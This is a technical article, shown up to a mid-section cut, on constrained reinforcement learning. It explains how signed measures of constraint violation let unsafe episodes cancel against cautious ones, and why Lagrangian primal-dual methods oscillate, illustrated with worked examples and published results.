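# Error Cancellation and Strong Measures of Constraint Violation in Reinforcement Learning

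## Learning to act under constraints in an unknown environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its behaviour by acting in an environment and observing the rewards that follow. Many tasks also have limits. A car should arrive soon without leaving the road, and a program that bids for advertising should win auctions without emptying its budget. Constrained reinforcement learning expresses such a limit through a second quantity, called a cost, whose expected total must not exceed a fixed threshold. A learner that does not yet know the costs of its actions will sometimes exceed the threshold, and researchers judge it partly by how much it does so over the whole course of learning. The simplest way to add up these excesses lets a cautious attempt offset a dangerous one, so a learner can be unsafe half the time and still have a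 total violation of zero.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of states. At each step the learner sees the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 monograph by Eitan Altman, also attaches a cost to each action. In its finite-horizon form, there are finitely many states and actions, each episode starts from a fixed state and lasts H steps, and the reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1.

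A policy π gives, for each step h and state s, the probability π_h(a|s) of taking each action a. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of an episode played with π, which is the policy's value, and C(π) for its expected total cost. With a threshold α, the task is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ α.

If there are several constraints, each has its own cost and its own threshold.

The smallest case that requires mixing actions has one state, one step and two actions. "Fast" has reward 1 and cost 1, "slow" has reward 0 and cost 0, and the threshold on expected cost is 0.5. A policy is a single number x, the probability of playing fast, and its expected reward and expected cost both equal x. The best policy within the threshold therefore plays each action with probability 0.5 and has an expected reward of 0.5. Always playing fast would exceed the threshold by 0.5, and always playing slow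 would earn no reward.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, which backward induction finds by choosing the best action in every state at the last step and then working back to the first. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that constraints can break this procedure. The right action in one state may then depend on how much cost the policy incurs in other states. An optimal policy may also have to randomise, but only to a limited extent. For costs averaged over an endless run instead of an episode, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more states than there are constraints.

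The constraint limits the expected cost. The half-and-half policy satisfies it exactly, even though each run has a cost of either 0 or 1 and half the runs exceed the limit of 0.5. Even the strict measures of violation allow this averaging within a policy, but unlike the simple sum, they do not also allow averaging across episodes.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

In a task with several steps, R(π) is an awkward function of the policy's probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late state is a product of many earlier choices. A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy lists, for every step, state and action, the probability q_h(s,a) that the learner is in state s at step h and takes action a. Reward and cost are linear in these numbers:

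R(π) = Σ q_h(s,a) r_h(s,a) and C(π) = Σ q_h(s,a) c_h(s,a),

where the sums run over all steps, states and actions, and r and c are the expected reward and cost of each.

A table of numbers is an occupancy measure if its entries are non-negative, the first step matches the starting state, and the probability of being in a state at step h equals the probability that flows into it from step h − 1. These conditions are also linear, so finding the best policy that satisfies the constraints is a linear programme, for which reliable solvers exist. It has one variable for each combination of step, state and action. Dividing q_h(s,a) by the sum of q_h(s,b) over all actions b then gives the policy π_h(a|s). In the two-action example, q(fast) is x and q(slow) is 1 − x, and the programme is to maximise x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 0.5.

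### The Lagrangian and the price of cost

Another way to solve the problem replaces the constraint by a price. The Lagrangian is the function

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − α), with λ ≥ 0,

and λ, the multiplier or dual variable, is what the learner pays for each unit of cost. For a fixed λ the term λα is a constant, and what remains is an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward is r − λc. Backward induction works again. The hard part is now to find the right price.

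The constrained problem can be viewed as a game in which an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is unsafe, the opponent raises λ without limit. If it is safe, the best the opponent can do is leave the learner with R(π). Maximising over policies against this opponent therefore gives the constrained optimum. Strong duality means that the value is the same if the opponent has to choose λ first and the learner then responds. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) bases its algorithm on this result, which Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019.

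In the example, L = x − λ(x − 0.5), or (1 − λ)x + 0.5λ. When λ is below 1, the best response is always fast, which gives 1 − 0.5λ. When λ is above 1, the best response is always slow, which gives 0.5λ. The opponent's optimal multiplier is λ = 1, where these two lines cross at a value of 0.5, exactly what the best safe policy earns. But at λ = 1 every x gives the same L, including x = 1, so the optimal multiplier does not single out the correct policy. If λ is slightly below or above 1, a learner that plays its best response goes to one of the two extremes, which leads to the oscillation that later causes trouble.

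The upper bound on the optimal multiplier λ depends on the Slater gap, the largest margin by which some policy satisfies every constraint at once. In the example, Slow has a cost of 0 against a threshold of 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. Suppose there is a single constraint and some policy satisfies it with margin g > 0. The Lagrangian of that policy is its reward plus λg, and at the optimal multiplier no policy's Lagrangian exceeds the reward of the best safe policy. So λ is at most the difference between the two policies' rewards divided by g, and therefore at most H/g. In the example, the first bound is 0.5/0.5 = 1, which is exact, and the second is 2.

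Algorithms use such a bound to cap the multiplier, so many of their guarantees contain a factor of one over the gap. When the gap is tiny, the multiplier can be very large. Strong duality can hold without any gap, at least where costs are long-run averages. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves strong duality without assuming a gap, and uses the gap only to bound the multiplier.

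### Learning while acting

The discussion so far assumes that the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are known. In the online problem, the learner knows the states, the actions and usually the thresholds, and must learn the rest by acting over K episodes. Before episode k, it chooses a policy π_k using data from all earlier episodes. It then follows π_k for H steps and records the states, actions, rewards and costs, usually with noise. It observes nothing about actions it did not take. It also never observes the expected cost C(π_k) directly. For example, the half-and-half policy has an expected cost of 0.5, but the cost of any single episode is either 0 or 1.

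Two running totals measure performance. Regret is the reward the learner gives up relative to the best policy that satisfies the constraints, and constraint violation is the expected cost in excess of the threshold. The usual aim is for both to grow sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the number of episodes K, so that the average per episode tends to zero. The common target is growth proportional to √K, where quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the total.

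The learner estimates each reward, cost and transition probability by the average of what it has seen, and surrounds the average with a confidence width that very probably covers the error. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, use the following width for the cost of an action in a state that the learner has tried n times:

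√( 4 ln(K·S·A·m/δ) / n ), capped at 1,

with S states, A actions, m constraints and an allowed failure probability δ. To halve the width the learner has to try the action four times as often.

Optimism under uncertainty means planning as if the unknown quantities took the most favourable values within these widths. The learner adds the width to each reward estimate and subtracts it from each cost estimate. For transitions, Efroni and colleagues either let the planner choose the most favourable model within the confidence limits or fold the uncertainty into a larger bonus. As long as the true values lie within the widths, the best safe policy always satisfies the estimated constraints, and the optimum of the planning problem is at least as good as the true one. If the chosen policy does worse than planned, it must have reached a state and action whose estimates were still uncertain, and the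 visit narrows the width there. The widths shrink as 1/√n after n visits, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n, so the errors add up to something of order √K.

This optimism can be unsafe, as the example shows. Suppose K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, there is no noise, and the learner plays whichever policy looks best under its optimistic estimates. The width for fast stays above 0.5 until the learner has played it 170 times. Until then, the optimistic cost of always playing fast, which is 1 minus the width, is below the threshold. The learner therefore plays fast in each of the first 170 episodes and exceeds the threshold by 0.5 every time, even though it saw a cost of 1 in the first episode. A working system would use narrower widths than those chosen for proofs, but it would still treat some actions as safe when they might not be.

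Learners differ in how they get from estimates to the next policy.

- A linear-programming learner solves the programme over occupancy measures afresh in every episode, with optimistic estimates in place of the true values, and plays the solution.
- A dual learner plays the best policy for optimistic reward minus λ times optimistic cost, then raises λ if that policy's estimated cost is above the threshold and lowers it if the cost is below.
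- A primal-dual learner adjusts λ in the same manner but changes its policy only a little each time, by multiplying each action's probability by the exponential of a small step size times the action's estimated value at the current price, and rescaling.

Solving the linear programme takes a lot of computation when there are many states, so most practical systems use the Lagrangian approach. But Efroni and colleagues could bound the strict total, in which nothing offsets a violation, only for their linear-programming learners. For their dual and primal-dual learners, they bounded the signed sum.

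### Why some violation is unavoidable

Without prior knowledge, a learner cannot guarantee that it will never exceed the threshold. A small change to the example shows why. Suppose slow costs 0.2 instead of 0, and the learner cannot tell which of its two buttons is fast. If it presses the first button with probability x, its expected cost is 0.2 + 0.8x in one of the two possible worlds and 1 − 0.8x in the other. These add up to 1.2, so the learner's first policy has an expected cost of at least 0.6 in at least one world. Both worlds have a safe policy, which is to always press the slow button, but the learner does not yet know which button that is.

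Knowing some safe policy removes this first obstacle but may leave another. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) describes a learner that starts with a set of actions it can certify as safe, each worse than the best by at least some amount c. If even perfect knowledge of those actions would not certify any others, a learner that must be safe in every round never leaves the set, and its regret is at least c times the number of rounds. *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, any algorithm that meets the threshold in every round with high probability has regret that grows linearly.

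A learner can explore without violating the constraint if it knows a policy whose expected cost is below the threshold by some margin, called the slack. In the original example, where the threshold is 0.5, a learner that knows slow costs 0 and that no cost exceeds 1 can safely play fast with probability up to 0.5 from the first episode. If the known policy had cost exactly 0.5, adding even a small probability of an untried action might have violated the constraint. This matches the finding of Bernasconi and colleagues that regret is linear when the known strategy's cost equals the threshold, and of order √K divided by the slack when it is strictly below.

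*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2021) gives an algorithm for CMDPs that starts by playing a known safe policy. Once it has enough data to confirm that this policy satisfies the constraint with slack, it uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs, choosing only among policies that would be safe even if every cost were at the top of its confidence range. With high probability it never violates the constraint, and its regret over K episodes grows only as √K, though it is also inversely proportional to the slack.

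Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, consider it common to have such a policy in applications, because doing nothing is often safe. That is plausible for the advertising program, which can decline to bid, but less so for a car already moving in traffic.

When no safe policy is known in advance, researchers bound the total constraint violation instead of ruling it out. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) makes the same distinction for linear bandits, which are one-step problems where reward and cost are linear in the action: zero violation requires a known safe action, and without one a learner can guarantee at most that total violation grows sublinearly. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) also allows occasional violations and bounds their sum over K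 episodes, but explicitly warns that this bound does not make each episode safe.

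## Signed violation and how errors cancel

The simplest measure of safety during learning adds up how far the expected cost of each episode lies above or below the threshold. Efroni and colleagues define it together with a matching measure for reward. Write π* for the best policy that satisfies the constraint. After K episodes with the policies π_1, …, π_K,

signed violation = Σ (C(π_k) − α) and signed regret = Σ (R(π*) − R(π_k)),

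where both sums run over all episodes k. If there are several constraints, each has its own sum, and the signed violation is the largest of them. The definitions use the true expected cost and reward of each policy, so luck within an episode plays no part.

An episode with expected cost below the threshold adds a negative term, which offsets an unsafe episode with an excess of the same size. This is error cancellation. Strong violation replaces each term by its positive part, so that a cautious episode counts as zero. No number is larger than its positive part, so every upper bound on strong violation is also an upper bound on signed violation. Efroni and colleagues remark that the converse fails, and the size of the difference is easy to write down:

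strong violation = signed violation + unused allowance,

where the unused allowance is the sum of α − C(π_k) over the episodes that stayed below the threshold. A small signed violation is therefore weak evidence of safety, unless the learner also stayed close to the threshold in its safe episodes.

The order of the episodes also matters. The signed bounds of Efroni and colleagues hold at every point up to episode K, so a learner that meets them cannot start with a very long unsafe streak and offset it later. It can, however, start with a long safe streak and violate the constraint afterwards. For example, if a thousand episodes at 0.5 below the threshold are followed by a thousand at 0.5 above it, the running total is never positive.

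For some purposes, it is right to let violations cancel. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) studies tasks whose rewards, costs and transitions drift over time. It takes the positive part only after summing, which turns a negative total into zero but still lets episodes offset one another. One reason given is that the aim in supply chains and energy systems is to balance supply with demand, and Ding and Lavaei regard a policy as safe if the two balance in the long run. That makes sense where a warehouse or a battery carries a surplus from one period to the next. Driving has no such surplus to carry over, and Müller and colleagues object that driving too carefully in one episode does not make up for hitting a wall in another.

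### Why rewards cancel too

If a constraint lowers the reward the learner can get, then some unsafe policy has a higher value than π*. Playing that policy for an episode adds a negative term to the signed regret. In the two-action example, π* plays fast half the time and has an expected reward of 0.5. Always playing fast has a reward of 1 and adds −0.5 to the signed regret, while always playing slow adds +0.5. A learner that alternates between these two policies never plays π*, but its signed regret and signed violation are both zero, the same as if it had played π* in every episode.

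Müller and colleagues give a similar example with an investor who has three options and a budget of 0.5. The risky option has reward 1 and cost 0.9, the cautious one has reward 0.2 and cost 0.1, and the compromise has reward 0.6 and cost 0.5. (The paper prints the first two rewards in the opposite order, but its description of the options makes the intended order clear.) Any cost above the budget is debt. An investor who alternates between the risky and cautious options averages a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0.5 per episode, so the signed totals are the same as for one who always takes the compromise. But the alternating investor goes 0.4 over budget in every second episode and accumulates a debt of 200 over 1,000 episodes, while the other has none.

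### Why Lagrangian proofs yield the signed sum

Consider a dual method with one constraint, in a known environment. It starts with the multiplier λ_1 = 0. In episode k it plays the policy π_k that maximises R(π) − λ_k C(π), and then it sets

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η (C(π_k) − α)),

where η is the step size. Taking the maximum with zero can only raise the result, so

η (C(π_k) − α) ≤ λ_{k+1} − λ_k.

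When these inequalities are added over K episodes, all the intermediate multipliers drop out, which leaves

signed violation ≤ λ_{K+1} / η.

Except that it cannot fall below zero, the multiplier equals the step size times the running sum of signed violations. If the multiplier stays below some limit, the signed sum stays below that limit divided by the step size.

To see that it does, let λ* be the optimal multiplier. At price λ_k the learner's policy does at least as well as π*, and π* satisfies the constraint, so λ_k (C(π_k) − α) ≤ R(π_k) − R(π*). At price λ*, by strong duality, no policy's Lagrangian exceeds R(π*), so R(π_k) − R(π*) ≤ λ* (C(π_k) − α). Together these give

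(λ_k − λ*) (C(π_k) − α) ≤ 0.

If the multiplier is above λ*, the policy cannot be unsafe, so the multiplier cannot rise. One step from λ* or below raises it by at most ηH. The multiplier therefore never exceeds λ* + ηH, so the signed violation is at most λ*/η + H.

The regret bound follows from squaring the update, which gives λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k (C(π_k) − α) + η²H². Summing over the episodes shows that −Σ λ_k (C(π_k) − α) is at most ηH²K/2, and by the first of the two inequalities above, so is the signed regret. A smaller step size improves the regret bound but worsens the violation bound, and with η proportional to 1/√K both are of order √K.

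Efroni and colleagues need a more general argument, because their learner has several constraints and works with estimates. For one constraint and a known environment, its core is that every fixed number λ ≥ 0 satisfies

signed regret + λ × signed violation ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηH²K/2.

Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret. Bounding the violation takes a positive constant λ and a theorem from convex optimisation, since the signed regret may be negative. The same λ multiplies the violation term of every episode, safe or unsafe. A bound on strong violation would need a λ that is positive in unsafe episodes and zero in safe ones, but the argument works only if λ stays constant, because each switch would add to the right-hand side of the bound.

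### The bounds of OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP

Efroni and colleagues turn this reasoning into two learning algorithms for unknown environments, the dual OptDual-CMDP and the primal-dual OptPrimalDual-CMDP. The primal-dual algorithm takes less computation because it only evaluates its current policy instead of solving for the best one. It also caps the multiplier, because otherwise the values in the policy update could grow without limit. Both algorithms update the multiplier using the estimated excess cost instead of the true one, and the accumulated estimation error adds another term of order √K.

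| Algorithm | Signed regret | Signed violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptDual-CMDP | √(S𝒩H⁴K) + ρ√(mH²K) | (1 + 1/ρ) √(mS𝒩H⁴K) |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | √(S𝒩H⁴K) + (1 + mρ) √(H⁴K) | (1 + 1/ρ) √(mS𝒩H⁴K) + m√(H⁴K) |

The table omits logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with K. S is the number of states, m is the number of constraints, and 𝒩 reflects how many transitions are possible. The number ρ is the tighter of the previous section's two bounds on the optimal multiplier. A larger ρ increases the regret bound but not the violation bound, because OptDual-CMDP uses a step size proportional to ρ, which makes the multiplier rise faster when its optimal value may be large.

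All four entries grow as √K, the same rate that Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming algorithms achieve for the strong totals. They left open whether Lagrangian methods could match those stronger guarantees, but did not think a more careful proof would be enough. They traced OptDual-CMDP's weaker guarantee to the known convergence results for dual projected gradient descent, the optimisation method it is based on.

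### A dual method on the two-action problem

The two-action example supports their suspicion. The learner knows all rewards and costs, so it makes no estimation errors, and it runs for K = 10,000 episodes with a step size of 0.01. This is the value given by OptDual-CMDP's step-size formula, ρ/(H√(mK)), when ρ, H and m are all 1, as they are here.

The multiplier starts at 0, so the learner plays fast. Each fast episode exceeds the threshold by 0.5 and raises the multiplier by 0.005. After 200 such episodes, all unsafe, the multiplier reaches 1. At that value the two actions tie. Suppose the learner then picks slow. The multiplier falls to 0.995, the learner plays fast again, and the multiplier returns to 1. The remaining 9,800 episodes alternate between safe and unsafe in this way.

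In total, 5,100 episodes exceed the threshold by 0.5 and 4,900 fall below it by 0.5. The signed violation is 0.5 × (5,100 − 4,900) = 100, which equals the final multiplier divided by the step size. The strong violation is 0.5 × 5,100 = 2,550. The signed regret is −100, so by that measure the learner does better than the best safe policy, but only because it breaks the constraint slightly more often than it respects it.

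One might hope that a smaller step would calm the process down, but it makes matters worse:

| Step size | Unsafe episodes at the start | Signed violation | Strong violation | Excess in an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 2,505 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100 | 2,550 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.5 |

A smaller step size prolongs the first unsafe stretch and leaves the later swings as large as before. Running more episodes does not help either. With a million episodes and a matching step size of 0.001, the signed violation rises tenfold to 1,000, in line with √K. The strong violation rises almost a hundredfold to 250,500, which is still about a quarter of the number of episodes.

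This happens because the best response to any multiplier other than 1 is deterministic, either always fast or always slow. In every episode with a deterministic policy, the learner either exceeds the threshold by 0.5 or falls 0.5 short of the best safe reward. Its strong violation and strong regret therefore add up to K/2 whatever the step sizes or estimates, so they cannot both grow sublinearly. In the run above they are 2,550 and 2,450. OptDual-CMDP plans by backward induction and plays deterministic policies, so a better analysis cannot give it both strong guarantees unless the algorithm itself changes.

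Dual methods can fail to settle on the optimal policy even when it is deterministic. In the investment example, the compromise is a deterministic option that is both safe and optimal. But the risky option is better than the compromise when the multiplier on cost is below 1, and the cautious option is better when it is above 1. At exactly 1, all three tie. A dual method would take the compromise only if it happened to break that tie in the compromise's favour, and otherwise it would swing between the two extremes.

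Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the underlying mistake the scalarization fallacy. The mistake is to assume that a constrained problem can be solved by finding the optimal multiplier, merging reward and cost into one reward, and solving the resulting ordinary problem. This can fail because the constrained problem may require a random policy, which the ordinary one never does. They note that the method comes close to the right answer when the threshold is near the lowest or highest attainable value, because one of the two signals then dominates.

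Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, likewise construct a simple problem in which no weighted combination of rewards leads to the desired policy. They make the multiplier part of the state given to the policy and keep updating it while the policy runs. They prove that this procedure samples actions from the optimal policy. The multiplier's movement is then part of the solution, which suits a task where only long-run averages matter.

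### Small policy steps circle the solution

A primal-dual method does not jump to the best response, so it can pass through policies between the two extremes. That does not mean it settles on the right one. In the two-action example the Lagrangian x − λ(x − 0.5) can be rewritten as

0.5 − (x − 0.5)(λ − 1).

The solution is x = 0.5 and λ = 1. The remaining term is the product of u and v, the signed distances of x and λ from these values. The learner tries to make this product small and its opponent tries to make it large. Moskovitz and colleagues use this kind of product to illustrate the general problem. In each round, plain gradient steps replace u by u − ηv and v by v + ηu, so the squared distance from the solution, u² + v², grows by the factor 1 + η². Each step is at a right angle to the direction of the solution, so the pair spirals outwards for every positive step size. If the step size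 is proportional to 1/√K, the distance grows by no more than a constant factor over K rounds, and the average of the points approaches the solution as K increases, although the last point does not.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP changes its policy by multiplicative steps, which bend this path but do not close it in on the solution. In the two-action example, and again with known costs, each update adds η(1 − λ) to the log-odds of playing fast, ln(x/(1 − x)), and η(x − 0.5) to λ. For small steps, the quantity

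−½ ln(x(1 − x)) + ½(λ − 1)²

stays constant, so x and λ travel round a closed loop. Suppose that the learner starts at x = 0.5 and λ = 0, with the multiplier capped at 2, which is H divided by the Slater gap. The probability of playing fast then swings between about 0.10 and 0.90, while λ moves between 0 and 2. The step size does not appear in the formula. Halving it doubles the number of episodes in each loop and does not change the swing. Each loop adds the same excess cost per episode on average, so the strong violation again grows in proportion to K.

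### Oscillation in small simulated problems

Müller and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens when the learner has to discover its environment. They generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions, episodes of five steps, deterministic rewards, and transition probabilities unknown to the learner. A constraint drawn independently of the reward would have been too easy to satisfy, because two random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. They therefore made the constraint oppose the reward by setting each action's cost to its reward plus a little Gaussian noise. They ran the primal-dual and the dual algorithm of Efroni and colleagues for 4,000 episodes at each of six step sizes between 0.05 and 0.2, averaged five runs per setting, and reported the setting with the best strong totals. They also ran regularised versions of both algorithms for comparison.

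The unregularised primal-dual algorithm swung above and below the threshold throughout the run. A larger learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller, as in the loop calculation. The unregularised algorithms did better than the regularised ones by the signed measures but worse by the strong measures. Their signed regret for reward could be negative, as in the two-action example.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the strong totals of the unregularised algorithms might look sublinear on the plots. They infer linear growth from the individual episodes, where the oscillations do not fade. This extrapolates from 4,000 episodes, but the theory gives good reason to believe it. The experiments also cover only environments where the constraint conflicts with the reward. Oscillation was similar with other random seeds and problem sizes, but without that conflict there would be little of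 it. Real constraints often do conflict with the goal, as in their example of a vehicle that could arrive sooner by speeding.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, found the same pattern in a larger random problem with 20 states, five actions and episodes of five steps. Across five seeds, the primal-dual baseline of Efroni and colleagues oscillated and its strong violation kept growing. In a separate test, Zuo and colleagues removed the regularisation from their own method, and severe oscillations returned. The second test is stronger evidence because it changes only one component of the algorithm.

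### Oscillation in deep reinforcement learning

The same problem appears when the policy is a neural network. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained simulated robots in Safety Gym, a set of tasks that require reaching goals while avoiding hazards. With the ordinary Lagrangian method, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the environments.

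Their explanation comes from control engineering. The multiplier update is an integral controller, which responds to the accumulated sum of past errors. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the threshold, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the threshold. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the threshold, and the multiplier starts to fall only once the cost is below it. In their plots the multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They added a proportional term, which reacts to the current excess, and a derivative term, which reacts when the cost is rising. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and the derivative term prevented overshoot.

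Stooke and colleagues also measured safety in a way that rules out cancellation. Their cost figure of merit sums only the positive part of the excess during training, so it is very close to strong violation. Adding the proportional term lowered this figure in all four environments they examined in detail, across a wide range of multiplier learning rates.

One result from Stooke and colleagues seems to contradict Müller and colleagues. When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate, the oscillations became smaller as well as faster, and eventually disappeared. The results probably differ because they changed only the multiplier's rate, whereas Müller and colleagues used one step size for both the multiplier and the policy. The two-action loop fits this explanation: if the multiplier's steps are a hundred times larger than the policy's, and both are still small, x swings only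 between about 0.45 and 0.55. In the robot tasks, however, the fast multiplier jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. A fast multiplier also goes against the convergence proofs of the time, which required the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. But Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier can let many unsafe policies through before the penalty takes full effect.

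Averaging across training runs can also hide swings in behavior. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. When they averaged several runs, learning looked stable. But individual runs swung between walking normally and lying on the ground, and often ended at one of these extremes. The runs are at different points in the cycle at any given moment, so their errors cancel in the average, much as the errors of successive episodes cancel in the signed sum.

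Recent work still addresses this problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that primal-dual learning can oscillate and that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy violate its constraints. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the multiplier update with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. This method includes the classic update and the one by Stooke and colleagues as special cases. So far, the evidence that it reduces oscillation comes from simulated environments.

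Another remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty for violating the constraint. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) compares it with the standard Lagrangian and reports that the augmented version has steadier multipliers and approaches the safety threshold much faster. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a harder problem, where a neural network assigns each state its own multiplier. The network makes the oscillation worse, partly because a high multiplier learned near a hazard can spread to neighbouring states that are safe.

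## Counting only the unsafe part of each episode

Strong violation adds up only the positive parts of the excesses. Efroni and colleagues write the positive part as [x]+, the larger of x and zero. With m constraints, whose expected costs are C_1, …, C_m and whose thresholds are α_1, …, α_m, they define

strong violation = max_i Σ [C_i(π_k) − α_i]+ and strong regret = Σ [R(π*) − R(π_k)]+,

where both sums run over all K episodes. An episode that earns more than π* adds nothing to the strong regret.

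With several constraints, it matters that the strong violation sums over episodes before taking the maximum over constraints. Suppose a learner breaks one constraint by 0.5 in every odd episode and another by 0.5 in every even one. Each constraint's total is K/4, so the strong violation is also K/4, although no episode was safe. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) instead scores each episode by its largest excess over all constraints, which is 0.5 every time here, for a total of K/2. The two totals never differ by more than a factor of m, the number of constraints.

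*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* calls this measure "hard" violation, Stradi and colleagues call it "positive" violation, and Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, call it cancellation-free. The position of the positive-part bracket in the formula is a better guide than the name to whether episodes can cancel. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, describe hard violation as the more stringent metric, but the violation they bound takes the positive part of the whole sum, so episodes can still cancel.

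Each term is an expected cost under that episode's policy, so strong violation measures the risk a learner accepts at the start of an episode. Two learners can accept different risks and still have about the same number of bad outcomes. In the two-action example, a learner that alternates between fast and slow has a strong violation of K/4. A learner that flips a fair coin before each episode to choose between fast and slow has a strong violation of zero, because its policy is the half-and-half policy every time, but it also plays fast in about half the episodes.

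*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) applies this. Its learner ends up with several policies and plays them in rotation, which is enough to bound signed violation. If it instead plays a single mixed policy that draws one of them at random with suitable probabilities, its strong violation is of order √K, up to a logarithmic factor.

One could also clip the cost of each action before averaging. Fast exceeds the threshold by 0.5 and slow does not exceed it, so the half-and-half policy would have an excess of 0.25. Pandit and colleagues point out that this removes cancellation but imposes a different and more pessimistic constraint. It would rule out the policy that is optimal in the original problem.

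### What a small total guarantees

Suppose there is one constraint and the strong violation is at most B. If N episodes exceed the threshold by e or more, they alone contribute at least N × e, so

N ≤ B/e.

With m constraints, the limit on the number of episodes that break any of them by e or more is m times as large as with one. A bound on signed violation gives no such limit, as Müller and colleagues stress.

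How useful this is depends on how fast B grows. Suppose e = 0.1 and all constant factors are 1. If B is √K, at most 1,000 of the first 10,000 episodes can exceed the threshold by 0.1 or more, and at most 10,000 of the first million. Müller and colleagues proved the first bound on strong violation for an efficient primal-dual method, with B equal to K^(13/14). That is about 5,200 for 10,000 episodes and 373,000 for a million. Dividing either figure by 0.1 gives more than the total number of episodes, so the bound does not limit how many can exceed the threshold by that much. It starts to limit them only after 10^14 episodes, and it guarantees a share of at most one in ten only after 10^28, compared with 10,000 when B is √K.

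After more than 16 episodes, a bound of √K rules out alternating between fast and slow, because √K is then less than K/4. A bound of K^(13/14) takes about 268 million episodes to rule it out. Both bounds are sublinear, and in the limit both force the share of clearly unsafe episodes to zero, but only √K is informative for a run of realistic length. These are theoretical guarantees, and in the simulations of Müller and colleagues, their method did better than its bound.

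The limit applies to episodes that are unsafe by at least e. Müller and colleagues note that a learner can be strictly safe in most episodes by aiming at a slightly lower threshold. With 10,000 episodes and B = √K = 100, it could lower the threshold by 0.1. At most 1,000 episodes then exceed the lowered threshold by 0.1 or more, and all the others satisfy the original one. In the two-action example, the best policy under the lowered threshold earns 0.4 per episode instead of 0.5.

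A bound on the total does not guarantee that any particular episode is safe. A learner with B = 100 may exceed the threshold by 0.5 in each of its first 200 episodes. Another learner may exceed it by 0.5 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Its total over K episodes is at most 0.5√K, but its serious violations become rarer without ever stopping. A third may exceed the threshold by 1/(2√k) in every episode k, so that no episode is safe, and still have a total of at most √K.

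Kitamura and colleagues set a stricter requirement. Over an endless run, the number of episodes that exceed the threshold by more than e must, with high probability, stay below a fixed polynomial in 1/e for every e at once. The square-number pattern fails this requirement because its count is infinite. Meeting the requirement implies that the violation converges to zero. Their comparison of published algorithms lists OptCMDP, introduced by Efroni and colleagues, as having strong bounds on both reward and violation but no guarantee that its policies converge.

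### How the linear-programming learners keep the total small

Efroni and colleagues prove a bound of order √K for OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus, two linear-programming learners of the kind described in the first section.

OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus differ in how they treat the transition probabilities. OptCMDP searches over policies and transition models together. To keep the problem linear, it works with the probability z_h(s,a,s′) that the learner is in state s at step h, takes action a and arrives in s′. Confidence limits on the transitions become linear inequalities in z, and dividing z by its sums recovers both the policy and the model. OptCMDP-bonus plans with the average transitions observed so far and subtracts a larger bonus from each cost. This bonus is the confidence width for the cost plus H times the sum of the confidence widths for the transition probabilities.

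Let C̃_k(π) and R̃_k(π) be the cost and reward that the learner's optimistic model assigns to policy π in episode k. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true values lie within their confidence limits in every episode, and we assume that they do.

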